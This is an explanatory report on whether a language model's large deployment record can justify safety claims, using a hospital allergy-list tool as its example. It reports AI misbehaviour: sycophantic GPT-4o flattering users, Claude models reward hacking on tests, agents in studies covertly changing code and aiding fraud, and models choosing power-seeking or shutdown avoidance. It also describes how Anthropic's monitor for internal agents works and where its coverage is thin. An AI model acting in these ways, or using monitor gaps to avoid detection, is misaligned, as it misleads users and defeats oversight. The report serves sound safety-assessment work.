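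In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic's overall rating. But it thinks the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may be too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one. METR gives more weight to Opus 4.6's own record, and would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident.

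Anthropic has varied the weight it gives to past deployment. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) left out most evidence from after the release of Claude Opus 4, so that the analysis would also apply to later models. The February 2026 report relied on earlier models' records as one of several arguments. Two months later, *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) gave those records less weight as evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, because its abilities exceeded its predecessor's by a wider margin than in previous releases.

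In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A clean record is stronger evidence against harmful goals when deployment was more likely to reveal them. For example, suppose an assessor begins with a 10% suspicion that a model has harmful goals. If such a model had a 10% chance of escaping notice, a clean record lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If that chance was 90%, the suspicion falls only to about 9%. Even a billion more users would strengthen the evidence only if they made discovery more likely.

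### How much of a billion uses counts?

A device manufacturer needs a claim about a particular task, such as how often the model will leave an allergy off a patient's list. Let N be the number of past uses, s the share that resembled the new task, and d the share of failures that somebody would have reported. If nobody has reported a failure on that task, the failure-free bound from earlier gives, at 95% confidence,

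$$p \le \frac{3.0}{N\,s\,d}$$

where p is the chance of failure on one use. The product in the denominator is the number of checked trials to which the record is equivalent.

Suppose, for illustration, that people have used a model a billion times, and 1 use in 100,000 resembled reading a patient's notes for allergies. That leaves 10,000 relevant uses. If people would report only 1 failure in 100, a record with no reported failures is equivalent to 100 checked trials with no failures, and it supports a claim that the failure rate is at most about 3%. A pharmacist who checked the model's answers on 100 representative notes and found no errors would have equally strong evidence.

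Changing the two shares gives very different limits for the same billion uses:

| Illustrative case | Uses like the new task | Failures reported | Equivalent checked trials | Limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common task | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| Allergy list | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 3% |
| Allergy list, with errors that look right | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 30% |
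| Allergy list, with perfect reporting | 1 in 100,000 | All | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Very unusual task | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 | None |

More use does help. With the shares in the second row, it would take 300 billion uses to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. At 1,000 tokens per request, OpenAI's interface would handle that many in about two weeks. But its traffic is spread over several models, and the calculation still needs values for s and d. If the supplier overestimates either by a factor of ten, the true limit on the failure rate is ten times the calculated one. Suppliers publish figures for total use, but a buyer can rarely check the two shares.

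### What counts as a failure, and on which tasks?

IEC 61508 requires a component to have a restricted and clearly specified function for a proven-in-use claim, and a general-purpose model has no such function. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that one default behaviour cannot suit the preferences of 500 million users. For example, an encouraging reply may please one user and mislead another who asked the same question.

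Claims about a model's goals have a similar problem. METR complains that Anthropic never specifies, even roughly, what kind or frequency of bad behaviour would contradict its conclusion. If no threshold is set in advance, a developer can treat each new incident as too minor to count against the record.

A device manufacturer can define a narrow function for its product, such as listing a patient's drug allergies. An assessor can then recognise a failure, but most of the foundation model's billion uses no longer count as experience of that function.

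Published usage figures are little help in estimating the relevant share. OpenAI reports users, subscribers, tokens and revenue, but these figures do not show how often people use a model to read clinical notes. They suggest that the mix of uses is changing. Use of ChatGPT's search feature nearly tripled in a year. Business customers provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and the company expected business revenue to equal consumer revenue by the end of 2026. The failure-free bound assumes a steady mix of inputs, so an assessor could not simply add last year's requests to this year's.

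Anthropic acknowledges that it knows less about exactly how outside customers use its models than about how they are used within the company. A supplier may therefore be unable to provide the operational profile even if it wants to.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A supplier can change a model without changing its name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

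OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. By the next day it had restored an earlier version for all free users and was still doing so for paid users.

A very large number of people had used the earlier versions, but that use could not show the effects of a change OpenAI had not yet made. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. If the billion uses in the example were spread evenly over six versions, each would have about 1,667 uses relevant to the allergy list. With 1 failure in 100 reported, a clean record for one version would put an upper bound of about 18% on its failure rate, rather than 3%, and a seventh version would start with no uses.

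The episode also supports part of the supplier's argument, since wide use exposed the fault within days. A small trial might have taken much longer to reveal it. OpenAI could also restore a version that people had already used. However, it withdrew the faulty version only after the public had experienced the fault. That may be tolerable for a chat service, but a hospital could not accept learning from live use that a new version omits penicillin allergies.

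OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such feedback is poor at detecting sycophancy because people may well like a flattering answer when they receive it. Any harm comes later, when somebody acts on the advice.

A device manufacturer can pin a dated version of the model to avoid unannounced updates, at least until the supplier retires it. But the model's track record also depends on the safeguards around it. Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If Fable 5 produced no dangerous biological instructions in a year, that might be largely because of the safeguards, so a company could not use that record to justify running the model without them.

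A model's track record may no longer apply after even a modest amount of further training. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic warns that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect a model's alignment. It makes an exception only for patches that use less than 5% of the compute used for the original model's fine-tuning, and only when it has good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes a popular model on its own notes would seldom have grounds to claim the original model's record.

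### Who would notice a failure?

Central logging preserves a model's answers, but somebody still has to recognise which ones are wrong. If a model omits an allergy from a list, the logged list looks like thousands of correct ones. To find the omission, a reviewer would have to compare the list with the patient's notes.

Suppliers can also overlook failures in their own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these exchanges took place over eleven months. Anthropic failed to notice the gap earlier and disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report. A long period without detected failures is weak evidence if nobody has checked that the detection works.

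Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's programming tools shows what more deliberate detection can achieve. For more than 90% of employees, an automated supervisor examines at least 10% of the code changes and commands that Claude produces. It flags about 10,000 items a week, and another model removes common false alarms. A researcher then reads summaries of the remaining cases, as well as about 20 transcripts. In a test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks.

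If the supervisor examines 10% of harmful actions and flags 91% of those it examines, a single harmful action has about a 9% chance of raising a flag, and fifty independent ones have about a 99% chance of raising at least one. The system is therefore much more likely to detect repeated harmful behaviour than a single act. The real chances may be somewhat higher, because the supervisor also sees earlier actions from the same session. They may also be lower, because the filter could discard a true alarm, and Anthropic did not evaluate the filter in this test. Anthropic also says it has not measured how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour.

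Anthropic can learn of incidents involving outside users from sources such as thumbs-down ratings, emails and social media posts. It expects that affected users would tell it, directly or indirectly, about a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents. This seems reasonable when an agent deletes a company's files, since the company will soon notice the loss and know what caused it. But a patient who reacts to a drug may never learn that a language model prepared the allergy list, and so may not report the model's involvement.

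Schäbe and Braband assumed a working complaint system in their examples and noted that this was a separate issue. METR (2025) recommended incident tracking after reviewing Anthropic's pilot report. A supplier that wants to claim a failure rate would also need to estimate how many incidents its tracking misses.

Public incident records don't solve the problem. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies events from news articles. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), concerns the company's own disclosure about risks from an unreleased model. Companies that publish more about their problems may therefore appear more often, while errors that no journalist hears about will be missing. Calculating a failure rate from these entries would also require knowing how many uses produced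 them.

### Differences between testing, ordinary use and new work

Real use has an important advantage over laboratory tests, in which a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This problem is called evaluation awareness. METR expects that models can recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios, which weakens the evidence from them. People who use a model for their actual work do not create this problem, or at least not in the same way.

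Anthropic argues that its earlier models showed no major safety-relevant changes in behaviour between internal testing, general release and high-stakes work outside the company. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, sometimes wrote code that produced the answers a test expected without solving the problem. Users saw this after release, but Anthropic's testers had generally seen such faults beforehand. METR's reviewers are less reassured, because they know of some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment missed, and they suspect there is more.

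Claude Mythos Preview gave a clearer example of behaviour that early tests missed. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before using it more widely inside the company as an agent, which carries out tasks with software tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, when staff used the model under monitoring. Long tasks that involved networked systems were hard to test in that time.

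This is good evidence for observing models in use, but it also shows why a record of one kind of use may not cover another. A billion short conversations would contain few tasks that run for hours with access to a company's network. By the profile-change formula, a class of demand almost absent from the old record can account for most of the failures in the new setting.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues studied agents in simulated high-stakes jobs. Some agents covertly changed code, some helped users with fraud, and some mislabelled transcripts in a way that would affect later outcomes. The researchers designed these situations, so the case studies show that such failures are possible but not how common they are in ordinary work. A clean record from customers who only ask for recipes or summaries would not contradict these findings.

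In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 agent runs. The safeguards were off, so both the configuration and the context differed from those that produced the usual deployment record.

Behaviour can also change in one kind of work but not in others. Anthropic's February report compares how often models exploit flaws in how a task is scored, which is called reward hacking. The rate for Opus 4.6 was not significantly higher than for earlier models, except when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, where it was moderately more over-eager. An average over all uses could hide this difference, especially if few customers had used the graphical interface. A company that wanted an agent to click through hospital software would need the figures for that task.

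### One fault can reach every user

The exposure calculation treats 10,000 relevant uses as 10,000 independent trials, which is a generous assumption. Suppose they all came from 20 hospitals, each with its own style of notes, and the model fails only on certain styles. The record is then closer to 20 trials than to 10,000. Even if the hospitals would have reported any failure, a record with no failures would show with 95% confidence only that the model fails on fewer than about 14% of styles. The 10,000 uses would therefore give little assurance to a hospital with an unfamiliar style.

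Independence can also fail within a conversation. A language model may start afresh with each conversation, but its later answers depend on what it and the user have already written, so a thousand single questions are not equivalent to one conversation of a thousand messages. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

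A further difficulty is that everyone who uses a particular hosted version of a model depends on the same weights, and often on the same instructions from the supplier. If an update introduces a fault, it affects all of them at once, although each person sees it only when a request triggers it.

If each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of having a tool that misreads a certain drug name, the expected number with the problem is ten, whether they use unrelated tools or the same model. If the tools are unrelated and their faults independent, about ten hospitals will have the problem, and it is practically impossible for all 1,000 to have it. If they all use the same model, there is a 99% chance that none has the problem and a 1% chance that all of them do, in which case no unaffected hospital would be left to take over the work or notice that its results differed.

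The GPT-4o update could have affected any of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users within days. OpenAI could also withdraw it quickly because it controlled the model centrally, whereas a valve manufacturer could not do this for valves already installed in customers' plants. But restoring the old model could not reverse decisions people had already made.

A shared fault can also defeat a second check. A hospital might buy tools from two different companies and use one to check the other's allergy lists. If both tools are built on the same foundation model, they may miss the same entry, much as two copies of a sensor share the same software fault. Even tools built on different models may make some of the same mistakes if their training data overlaps.

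Anthropic's safety work has some of this dependence. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models to conduct or score parts of the assessment of Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.5 also powers the supervisor that examines code changes. The company trusts these evaluators mainly because people spent dozens of hours reviewing their outputs, but also partly because Opus 4.5 has behaved consistently in real use. The older model's track record therefore supports the case for the newer one in two ways, as evidence about how Anthropic trains its models and as a reason to trust the evaluator. An assessor should not count these as two independent pieces of evidence.

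### Which claims can the record support?

Wide use provides good evidence of availability, because users notice when a service stops responding and the supplier's instruments can record the interruption. The allergy tool's manufacturer could use a year of these records to estimate how often pharmacists will have to read the notes themselves. The estimate covers the supplier's computers and network as well as the model, so it would not apply to a copy that a hospital runs on its own machines.

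The record can also support claims about common tasks if users can recognise failures. If millions of people ask a model for short programs and run them immediately, many will quickly discover when one does not work, so the supplier could make a reasonable claim about how often such programs work. This reasoning does not extend to security, because a program with a security flaw may run without trouble for years.

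Known types of failure are easier to measure than unknown ones. Once a supplier has learned to recognise sycophancy, reviewers can look for it in a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for complaints. If they found 20 clear cases in 100,000 conversations, they could estimate a rate of about 1 in 5,000 for that version of the model and that mix of users. They would still have to estimate how many cases they had missed, and the result would not show how common any failure that nobody had thought to look for could be.

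A deployment record cannot establish that a model rarely makes dangerous errors on an uncommon task, particularly if the errors look like correct answers. It also gives little support for a new version, for an agent with new powers, or for the same model without its usual safeguards. The manufacturer of the allergy tool could reasonably cite a billion uses to show that the model can follow instructions and summarise ordinary English, but it could not use them to usefully estimate how often the model omits a penicillin allergy from the notes at a particular hospital.

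## What evidence can make up for a record that does not transfer?

The manufacturer of the allergy tool still has to justify a failure rate for the hospitals that will use it, and a billion uses elsewhere don't establish one. The manufacturer can test the tool on those hospitals' notes, release it gradually, estimate the rate of rare failures from smaller samples, or design the product so that the model's errors do less harm. Each option takes time or money and depends on its own assumptions.

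### Testing on the new profile

The manufacturer needs about 3,000 trials on randomly chosen patients, all without a failure, to claim with 95% confidence that the tool fails on fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. It needs about 30,000 to claim fewer than 1 in 10,000. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to read a patient's notes and check the tool's list, the smaller test takes 250 hours and the larger one 2,500.

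The tool also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. A tool that fails on 1 patient in 3,000 meets the target of 1 in 1,000, but has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If it fails on 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to 74%.

Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes a prohibitive amount of operation. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture for self-driving cars, compares the 20 million miles that Waymo claimed at the time with the 275 million needed to show, with 95% confidence, fewer deaths than human drivers cause. Prior knowledge can reduce the total. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite 69 million miles from conservative Bayesian inference, but that applies to an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times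 safer than the target.

An old record can replace some of the new tests, but each old test counts for much less than a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a case in which a self-driving vehicle moves from an area where 14% of scenarios are adverse to one where 9% are. Although the new area looks easier, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area replace only about 120 in the new one.

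The trials must also be a fair sample of future use. This is easier for the allergy tool, because hospitals have already written the notes and the manufacturer can draw patients at random from last year's files. A tool that answers typed questions has no such archive, since pharmacists will ask it questions they never asked a database. Bishop and colleagues describe the same problem for vehicles. A single test car cannot sample every region where the later fleet will drive, and driving in summer is weak evidence of how the cars will perform in winter.

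Testers who search for prompts that make a model fail learn how it fails but not how often, because they deliberately move away from the ordinary mix of prompts (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*). Their results therefore do not solve this problem, though they are useful for hazard analysis and repairs.

Reviewers also have to recognise the failures. If they miss one omission in five, the test needs 3,750 trials rather than 3,000. An allergy list has a right answer, but if the tool wrote discharge summaries, two doctors could reasonably disagree about whether leaving out a minor symptom counts as a failure. The manufacturer would have to specify narrower kinds of failure before the test, such as omitting a drug the patient still takes, and its claim would cover only those failures.

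### Introducing the component in stages

A company can also start with a few units and add more only while nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how fast the company may add them. Their assessor starts with confidence P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, such as an accident. After the system has run for a while without a mishap, the assessor asks how likely it is to run for k times as long again without one.

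A system without such a fault will certainly do so. For a system with one, let u be the chance that it would have survived the operation so far. The assessor doesn't know u and so uses the value that gives the lowest probability:

$$\min_{0 \le u \le 1} \frac{P + (1-P)\,u^{k+1}}{P + (1-P)\,u}$$

The worst case is a moderately dangerous fault, because a very dangerous one would probably have caused a mishap already and a very mild one probably won't cause one soon. With P at 80% and k at 3, the worst value of u is about 0.61, which gives a result of 90%. An assessor who starts 80% confident can therefore allow three times as much further operation as the system has already completed, at a 10% risk of a mishap.

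Nobody expects the software of a self-driving car to be free of faults. For a short trial, Bishop and colleagues instead use 80% confidence that the accident rate is no more than 1 in 100 million kilometres. At 10,000 kilometres a month, a car at that limit has only about a 1% chance of an accident in 100 months, so the assessor can treat the rate as zero during the trial. Their example starts with one car:

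| Stage | Cars | Clean car-months so far | Further car-months allowed at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 0 | None from the record |
| Month 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Month 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| From month 4 | 9 | 13 | 39, or 4.3 months |

Month 1 is the weak point because no earlier operation supports it. The assessor sees a 20% chance that the car is faulty and cannot rule out that a faulty car would crash almost at once. In the worst case, the risk in that month is therefore about 20%, twice the limit for every later stage.

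Even a small doubt can dominate the risk. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission. If the assessor gives the remaining 10% probability to a chance of 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. He suggests looking for a "backup" claim that holds even if the main one is wrong. Independent evidence that the chance is at worst 1 in 10,000 would reduce the overall risk to about 1 in 100,000. Such doubts are realistic. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

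A company can make the first stage safer by adding a protection that it later removes. A test car can carry a safety driver. A hospital can run the allergy tool in the background while pharmacists prepare their own lists, then compare the two. The hospital saves no time this way, but an allergy the tool misses harms nobody. The comparison also shows which errors the tool makes on that hospital's notes, though not whether pharmacists will become less careful once they rely on it.

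The permitted extension is an amount of use, so a growing fleet uses it up sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, and the extension lasts √(k+1) − 1 times the period so far. With k = 3, a year without failures justifies three more years for a fixed fleet but only one more for the growing fleet.

Bishop and colleagues require the system and its use to stay the same throughout. They expect this to hold more often for a vehicle in a mine or factory than for a car whose maker keeps updating it. A single mishap removes all the confidence, and repairing a learned system may make it better or worse. The short-trial approximation also fails at the scale of a popular model. An assessor would have to defend a mishap rate of about 1 in 100 billion requests to treat a billion requests as nearly free of risk, as in the example's first 100 car-months.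 The method seems much better suited to a few hospitals than to a worldwide release.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures in a large deployment from a small evaluation that may have produced none. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so their method uses each request's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that got a harmless answer in testing may still have a 1% chance of getting a harmful one.

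The researchers measure this probability p for every request in the evaluation and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above a given value tends to fall in a straight line as that value rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to requests too rare to appear in the evaluation.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the worst 1 in 100 patients' notes give the allergy tool at least a 0.1% chance of omitting an allergy, and the worst 1 in 1,000 give it at least a 1% chance. Extending the line gives these figures:

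| How rare the notes are | Chance of an omission | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The original method also worked fairly well for choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although they tested this with artificial multiple-choice questions.

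A factor of ten is the width of a whole SIL band, so these forecasts are better for deciding what to investigate than for claiming a SIL. A more basic limit for anyone reusing a component is that Jones and colleagues assume the evaluation and the deployment draw requests from the same distribution. They also tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. The manufacturer can use the method to extend results from a sample of a hospital's notes to more patients, but still needs that sample.

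A later test by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, was less favourable. They used real user prompts that had been marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the method works only if the straight line continues beyond the evaluation and the evaluation includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. If one patient in 50,000 has notes in two languages, and such notes confuse the tool, an evaluation of 1,000 patients will probably include no such patient, so the line will describe only the others.

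Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the average squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. It could help a developer before release. But it also creates a new version of the model, so a manufacturer that trained a widely used model this way could no longer cite the original's record.

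Other methods search for rare failures and then calculate how rare they are. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, create variations of them, and repeat. If each of four rounds keeps a tenth of the prompts, the last group represents 1 in 10,000 of the original distribution. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. But they used computer-generated prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. They warn that the results are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

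*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of how often a given request leads to a harmful answer. Its method steers the model towards such answers and then corrects for the steering. This could reduce the computation needed for the measurements that Jones and colleagues require, but it does not show which requests a new hospital will send.

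### Containing the component

The manufacturer can instead assume that the model will fail and limit the consequences, as medical-device makers do with software of unknown provenance (SOUP). It can give the model a smaller job, check its answers with a simpler component, and keep a way to operate without it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions such an arrangement for self-driving vehicles, called doer/checker/fallback. The doer proposes an action, the checker allows or blocks it, and the fallback takes over if the action is blocked.

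If nobody can justify an estimate of the model's error rate, the safety claim depends entirely on the checker and on a fallback that works when the checker rejects an answer. Relying on a checker is worthwhile if engineers can verify it by ordinary means. The infusion pump's limit only compares a rate with the maximum for the drug, so engineers can specify it completely and test it for every drug in the table, which they could never do for a language model that reads prescriptions.

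Bishop and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects a fixed obstacle with a laser sensor and brakes if the vehicle approaches too fast. They think such monitors could be simple enough to verify for vehicles in mines and factories. But on public roads, many dangerous situations are hard to detect and have no simple remedy, and passengers would not accept a car that brakes whenever its monitor gives an uncertain result.

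A checker that works well with one component may work badly with another. Suppose an old model makes an error in 1 case in 100. Its errors are mostly obvious, and the checker misses 1% of them, so 1 case in 10,000 has an undetected error. A new model makes an error in only 1 case in 1,000, but its errors are subtle and the checker misses half of them. Undetected errors rise to 1 case in 2,000, even though the new model makes fewer errors. A company that replaces the model behind a checker therefore has to measure the checker's miss rate again.

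That measurement is difficult when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 1 error in 100, engineers must see it catch about 300 errors in a row. If the model makes an error in 1 case in 1,000, they would have to examine about 300,000 cases to find that many. They can insert artificial errors instead, but the result is only reliable to the extent that those errors resemble real ones.

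Some tasks have no adequate checker. The hospital bought the tool to find allergies that appear in the notes but that staff never entered in the allergy field of the patient's record, so comparing the tool's output with that field can't reveal when the tool misses one. A checker that could detect those omissions would have to understand the notes, and would be about as hard to verify as the tool. A second language model may catch many errors in practice, but it needs its own reliability claim and may make the same mistakes.

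To check the list adequately, a pharmacist has to read all the notes, because the list alone doesn't show what is missing. That uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save. Containment also fails if there is no safe fallback, for example when a patient needs a decision within seconds and nobody else is available to make it.

### Writing down the context

The safety manual that IEC 61508 requires already contains assumptions about safe use. The supplier states the conditions under which its claims hold, and the integrator shows that the new system meets them. One line stating the largest horizontal velocity the software could handle would have let the Ariane 5 engineers compare that limit with their trajectory. The earlier engineers could have written that line because they had worked out which values might overflow.

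Some conditions for a learned model are just as definite. The allergy tool's manufacturer can state the model version, the settings, the languages and file types it tested, and the maximum note length. Ordinary code can check these conditions for each patient and send any case that doesn't meet them to the pharmacist.

Other conditions are harder to state because nobody wrote the rules that the model follows, so nobody knows exactly which features of the notes affect its errors. The manufacturer can still measure error rates for the features it suspects. Suppose the tool omits an allergy for 0.1% of patients with typed notes, 1% with scanned notes and 5% with notes in two languages. Each hospital can then combine these rates with its own shares:

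| | Typed | Scanned | Two languages | Expected omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.36% of patients |
| Hospital B | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.95% of patients |

Hospital B could cut its expected omissions by more than half by not using the tool on the bilingual notes. *CUBICS* (2026) develops a similar idea for learned components in self-driving vehicles. It estimates a separate failure probability for each situation and relates these probabilities to the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive.

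The figures are valid only if the notes within each group resemble those the manufacturer tested. Hospital B's typed notes may be full of local abbreviations that the manufacturer never saw. A small test can reveal a large difference. If the 0.1% rate applied, a test on 500 patients with typed notes would have about a 39% chance of at least one omission and less than a 1 in 500 chance of four or more. A hospital that found four could be confident that the manufacturer's figure was wrong for its notes. Finding no omissions would be much weaker evidence that the figure was right.

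Written assumptions can therefore partly work for a learned model, though they are better at ruling out unsuitable uses than at guaranteeing that the model will work in the others. The supplier of a general-purpose model has little reason to measure how well it handles allergy lists, so the tool's manufacturer would have to write these assumptions for its own product.

### Functional-safety standards for AI

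The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024 as *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It is a technical report, so it gives information rather than requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions.

ISO/IEC's September 2023 draft classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards can apply to it and by how much it affects the system. The draft describes a separate three-stage procedure for cases where compliance with those standards cannot be shown directly. An annex considers which techniques in the software part of IEC 61508 suit AI. The listed problems include the lack of a specification written in advance, which is also the main obstacle to writing context assumptions. The remedies include a supervision function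 that keeps the system within safe limits and a mechanism that detects trouble and switches to another channel.

The draft also warns that training a model on a growing number of common cases can steer it away from rare but real ones. A supplier that retrains its model on users' requests might therefore improve it for most people but make it worse for an unusual task. Wide use would then be a reason to test the model more on that task.

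ISO/IEC TS 22440 will succeed the report. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024, and lists the third part's latest stage as the close of voting on a committee draft, dated 11 April 2026. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part keeps the report's three uses of AI, including conventional functions that protect a system using AI. ISO published a separate specification on safety and AI for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

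According to IEC's summary of changes to Part 1, the scope of the third edition of IEC 61508 now includes a clarification on AI, but apart from references to outside guidance, the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis. An engineer who wants to use a learned model near a hazard will probably find it easier to justify a conventional safety function around the model than the model itself, because IEC 61508 already has detailed requirements for such functions.
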